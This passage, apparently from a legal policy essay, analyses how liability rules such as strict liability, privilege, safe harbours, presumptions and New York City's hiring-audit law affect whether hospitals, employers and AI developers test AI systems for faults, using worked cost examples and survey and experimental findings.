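The willful blindness doctrine has little effect on testing even when suspicion grows. After one nurse's report raises the chance of a flaw to 31%, testing is worthwhile if q exceeds about 0.22, but 31% is still below the high probability the doctrine requires. At 90%, the doctrine could well apply, but a hospital that sure of a flaw has little need to test for it. The doctrine therefore gives hospitals almost no reason to check for the moderately likely faults that tests are best at finding.

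### If the assumptions fail

If the test catches the flaw only 80% of the time, testing and fixing cost $64,000 on average, and $40,000 of expected harm remains. In a negligence case, the hospital's careful test may be a complete defence. If so, the hospital avoids the whole $200,000 × q, and testing saves it money if q exceeds 0.32. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay for what the test missed, so testing saves it money only if q exceeds 0.40.

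The calculation also assumes that the report does no other damage. If the hospital's lawyers expect it to add $50,000 to the cost of other claims, testing saves money only when q exceeds 0.60. Insurance can remove the financial incentive to test. If an insurer covers 80% of any award and charges the same premium whether or not the hospital tests, a hospital certain to lose in court would save only $40,000 by testing.

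Hospitals may also care about their patients and their reputations. A hospital that values each dollar of harm to patients at 35 cents or more would test even if it could never be sued. In the 2024 survey, most hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, so whether they test doesn't depend only on fear of liability.

Strict liability removes ignorance as a defence, but Ramakrishnan argues that this is a partial solution at best. Proof that a company knew of a danger can still lead a jury to award punitive damages or more for pain and suffering. A claimant must also still prove that the product caused the injury, so a company gains by not creating evidence of that. For example, a developer that rents out its model can keep logs showing whether an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the model for download instead, victims will find it harder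 to prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release, a choice that a jury could hold against it under negligence.

Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability works poorly when a company can't pay for the harm. A developer worth less than $1 trillion loses everything whether its model does $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so it gains nothing by choosing the safer release. Under negligence, the developer might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care by choosing the safer release.

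### The foreseeability paradox

*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) makes a similar argument about developers. People can't predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because models make different mistakes from people even when they write like them. Somebody has to study each model to find out what it does. Developers are best placed to do this, but they have the least incentive, because legal liability often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and their own research can make it foreseeable.

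One of Rane's examples is a hiring tool that never selects student athletes, redheads or people from a particular zip code. The law protects none of these groups, so the developer does not have to test for such biases and the rejected applicants have no basis for a lawsuit. In terms of the hospital calculation, q is zero whatever the developer knew, so changing the standard of knowledge would achieve nothing and only a duty to test or disclose would help.

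Negligence law already deals well with developers that choose not to find out. A developer that should have tested its model is careless even if it doesn't know what the test would have found. If courts apply this consistently, a developer that fails to test will be exposed to liability, but one that tests well can use its record as a defence.

Developers have other reasons to test. Business customers ask about faults, and a developer can't improve a model without measuring what it gets wrong. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish system cards with results from tests of how their systems could go wrong, so Rane goes too far in writing that they do not publicly reveal any such testing.

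This answer is right about the law but less convincing about lawsuits. A patient's family has to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the dropped negations. If the developer has a test report, the family can prove this easily. If nobody ran the test, the family must pay an expert to reconstruct what it would have found, perhaps on a version of the model that no longer exists. Not testing makes the developer more blameworthy but the case harder to prove, and the second effect could easily be larger. The paradox is therefore most serious for faults that are expensive to demonstrate afterwards and least serious for obvious ones, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide in a saved conversation.

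### Experiments on willful ignorance

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang ran the best-known experiment on avoiding unwelcome facts, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Students chose between two ways to divide money with an anonymous partner. Option A paid the student $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid each $5. Of 19 students who saw all the amounts, 74% chose B, the fair option.

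Another 32 students could see their own payments but not their partner's. There was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped between the two options, in which case option A was better for both of them. They could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% did not click. Among the 16 whose payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the fair option.

Those groups were small, but many researchers have since run versions of the experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. When participants could avoid the information, altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when they received it automatically. The results were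 consistent with people seeking an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

These percentages don't transfer to companies. The students decided alone, in a few seconds, about a few dollars, whereas a hospital has a safety officer whose job is to look for problems, and a serious mistake could cost it millions. But the students also had no lawyer warning them about evidence, and their information was free. A procurement manager who would have to spend $40,000, delay a project and possibly upset a superior has much stronger reasons not to ask. The experiments make it plausible that some employees avoid unwelcome facts even when the law gives them no reason to, but they can't show how often this happens in companies.

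### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried requiring employers to check for bias in automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in force since July 2023, an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

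The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

Very few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (under 5%) and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

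These numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because employers have "unfettered discretion to determine whether they are covered", as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) puts it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer with the résumé tool could say that its recruiters consider the score along with everything else, even though they rarely reach the bottom of the list. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has judged itself exempt or has no such tool, which is the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

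The published audits have serious faults too. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One audit used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people. Even audits of real applicants could combine data from several employers, so a company could publish one with little or no data on its own hiring.

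In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. More than half of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and complete data could reveal others. Under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group made the result look worst, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

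An audit under the city's law might not expose the résumé tool's gap penalty either. The audit compares applicants by sex and race, so a penalty for time out of work would show up only if gaps were much more common in one of those groups. The penalty's effect on applicants who had been ill might not show up at all.

The city has barely enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller covering July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

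The maximum penalty is large enough to justify an audit. At $1,500 per violation per day, one violation lasting a year could cost $547,500, so a 10% chance of paying that would justify spending $50,000 on an audit. But an employer that expects no enforcement has reason to skip the audit, which saves money and avoids publishing a number that a rejected applicant could cite. If many employers reason this way, that would explain the low publication rates, but so would employers not knowing about the law or seldom relying on such tools.

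### Safe harbours for testing

A legislature could protect deployers that test and keep records. For example, a hospital that documented its test would be immune from some claims, or a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. Deployers would benefit most, especially large ones that already employ people to run tests, and patients would benefit only if the tests were good enough to prevent injuries.

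A generous safe harbour would be easy to exploit. If q is 0.5, not testing costs the hospital $100,000, so a proper test is worth the $70,000 it costs. But if any documented test brought immunity, the hospital could spend $5,000 testing the system on a few easy notes and get the same protection. Patients would then be worse off than with no safe harbour.

The best evidence comes from pollution control. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement or would receive immunity for what they reported. Immunity therefore seems to encourage reporting, but to work best when a regulator might find the violation anyway.

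For AI, the protection should depend on the quality of the test and on what the deployer did with the result. The hospital would have to test the system on notes like its own, including difficult ones, and would lose the protection if it ignored a failure. A presumption of reasonable care is better than full immunity, because a family could still prove that the test was a sham.

### Legal privilege for audits

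Legal privilege lets a deployer examine a system without giving claimants the results. DLA Piper suggests that New York employers work with outside lawyers on a "privileged review" of their bias audits, to find and fix gaps before the city finds them. American law generally protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so an applicant can still ask for the system's rankings and have an expert analyse them.

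Employers and their lawyers gain directly from privilege. Applicants gain if employers run tests they would otherwise avoid, but they lose evidence when an employer finds a problem and does nothing. In the hospital's case, privilege could remove the extra $50,000 of liability that a report creates, which would lower the q at which testing pays from 0.60 back to 0.35.

But a hospital that has found the flaw must still decide whether to spend $300,000 on fixing it. If it considers only money, it will fix the flaw only when its chance of paying for the $2 million of harm is above 15%. A report in the hospital's files would normally make that chance very high. If the report is privileged and few families connect their injuries to the tool, the chance could fall below 15%, and the hospital would keep using a tool it knows to be faulty.

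Deployers could also exploit privilege by sending every test through a lawyer, publishing the good results and keeping the rest secret. Even an honest hospital might be afraid to warn other hospitals, because sharing a privileged report can end the privilege.

American credit law has a better version. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results privileged only if it takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. The lender loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself. A similar rule for AI would let the hospital keep its report on the dropped negations out of court only if it had dealt with the fault. The rule should also let hospitals warn one another without losing the privilege. How such a rule would affect how often AI deployers test is unknown.

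### Presumptions when evidence is missing

Courts could instead make missing evidence count against whoever should have collected it. Rane proposes that the law presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm people. A company could rebut these presumptions with published studies of the system's behaviour, independent tests on realistic cases, and data and code that outsiders can verify. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, a judge might require the developer to prove that it was not negligent. The EU's presumptions of defect work similarly, but they are too new for court rulings to show what difference they make.

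Injured people gain most from such presumptions because they no longer have to reconstruct a test that nobody ran. If a presumption raised the share of lawsuits that families win from 60% to 90%, q would rise from 0.30 to 0.45 and the hospital would test the tool. The presumption would not help families that never suspect the tool. If families traced only a third of the harm to the tool, q would be 0.30 even with the presumption.

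Ordinary American rules on lost evidence mainly penalise parties that fail to preserve records they once had, so a company that never created any usually escapes the penalty. Rite Aid's employees, for example, allegedly left most alerts without a recorded outcome. A useful presumption would need to cover records that a reasonable company would have created.

Rane also cites a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla long maintained it did not have the data that would show the cause of the crash, until the claimants hired a forensic expert to recover it. The claimants won a $329 million jury verdict, but few rejected job applicants could pay for such an expert.

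Companies could respond by producing thousands of pages that contain no useful test. Careful small deployers could also lose cases because they lacked good records. Courts should therefore expect different records from different organizations. A clinic might need only a log of missed pages and a few dozen checked cases, while the developer should have results for every use it advertises.

### Required tests

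A testing requirement works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. In the constructive-knowledge row of the table, not testing costs the hospital $60,000 and testing costs $70,000, so an expected fine of just over $10,000 would change its decision. The fine itself must be above $200,000 if inspectors catch one violator in 20, and above $10 million if they catch one in 1,000. No legislature is likely to impose a $10 million fine on a hospital for skipping a test.

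Patients and applicants gain if the tests are good, and auditors gain either way because they have more work to sell. New York's experience is the best evidence of how employers and auditors can exploit such a rule, by interpreting narrowly who is covered and by using data that has little to do with the employer's own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the regulator, which would publish them all on one page, and that auditors cover more groups of people. They also want employers to keep old audits online, because some replaced theirs with new ones.

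Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they are using it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). This spares employers the cost of meaningless audits, but gives them less reason to discover a bias that no applicant is likely to notice. Required tests are probably worthwhile where the harm is serious, its victims can't easily trace it, and a regulator can describe a good test in advance. Comparing paired résumés that differ only in an employment gap would be a good candidate.

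### Liability for developers that withhold known hazards

Under the last remedy, a developer that knew about the dropped negations and told nobody would have to compensate injured patients, or reimburse the hospital and the integrator for what they had paid. A warning can prevent the injury, and it saves deployers from having to search for a fault the developer has already found.

A developer that is liable only for hazards it knows about has the same reason to avoid looking as the hospital did, so it might test less. It could also send customers thousands of trivial warnings and claim to have disclosed everything. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone after failing to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or failing to employ independent experts to look for such risks. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove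 the incentive not to look, and concludes that the law must also require the leading developers to investigate.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that frontier developers document their safety measures and tests. The proposal draws on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Such records would help a court decide what a developer knew, which is otherwise hard for a patient's family to prove. The proposal is untested in AI, and developers could respond by recording less.

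Developer liability still looks like the best place to start, because one disclosure can help hundreds of deployers and nobody has to pay for another test. Courts or legislators could discourage developers from avoiding tests by treating them as knowing about any fault that a standard test would have revealed in a use they advertise. If a developer markets its model for reading clinical notes, skipping the test on abbreviated notes would no longer protect it from liability.

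Deployers would also need a small push to read what they receive. Vu suggests making the ethical option the default, although the research has mostly involved individuals. An integrator could automatically send every new hazard notice to a named person at the hospital, so a manager who preferred not to know would have to ask for the notices to stop.
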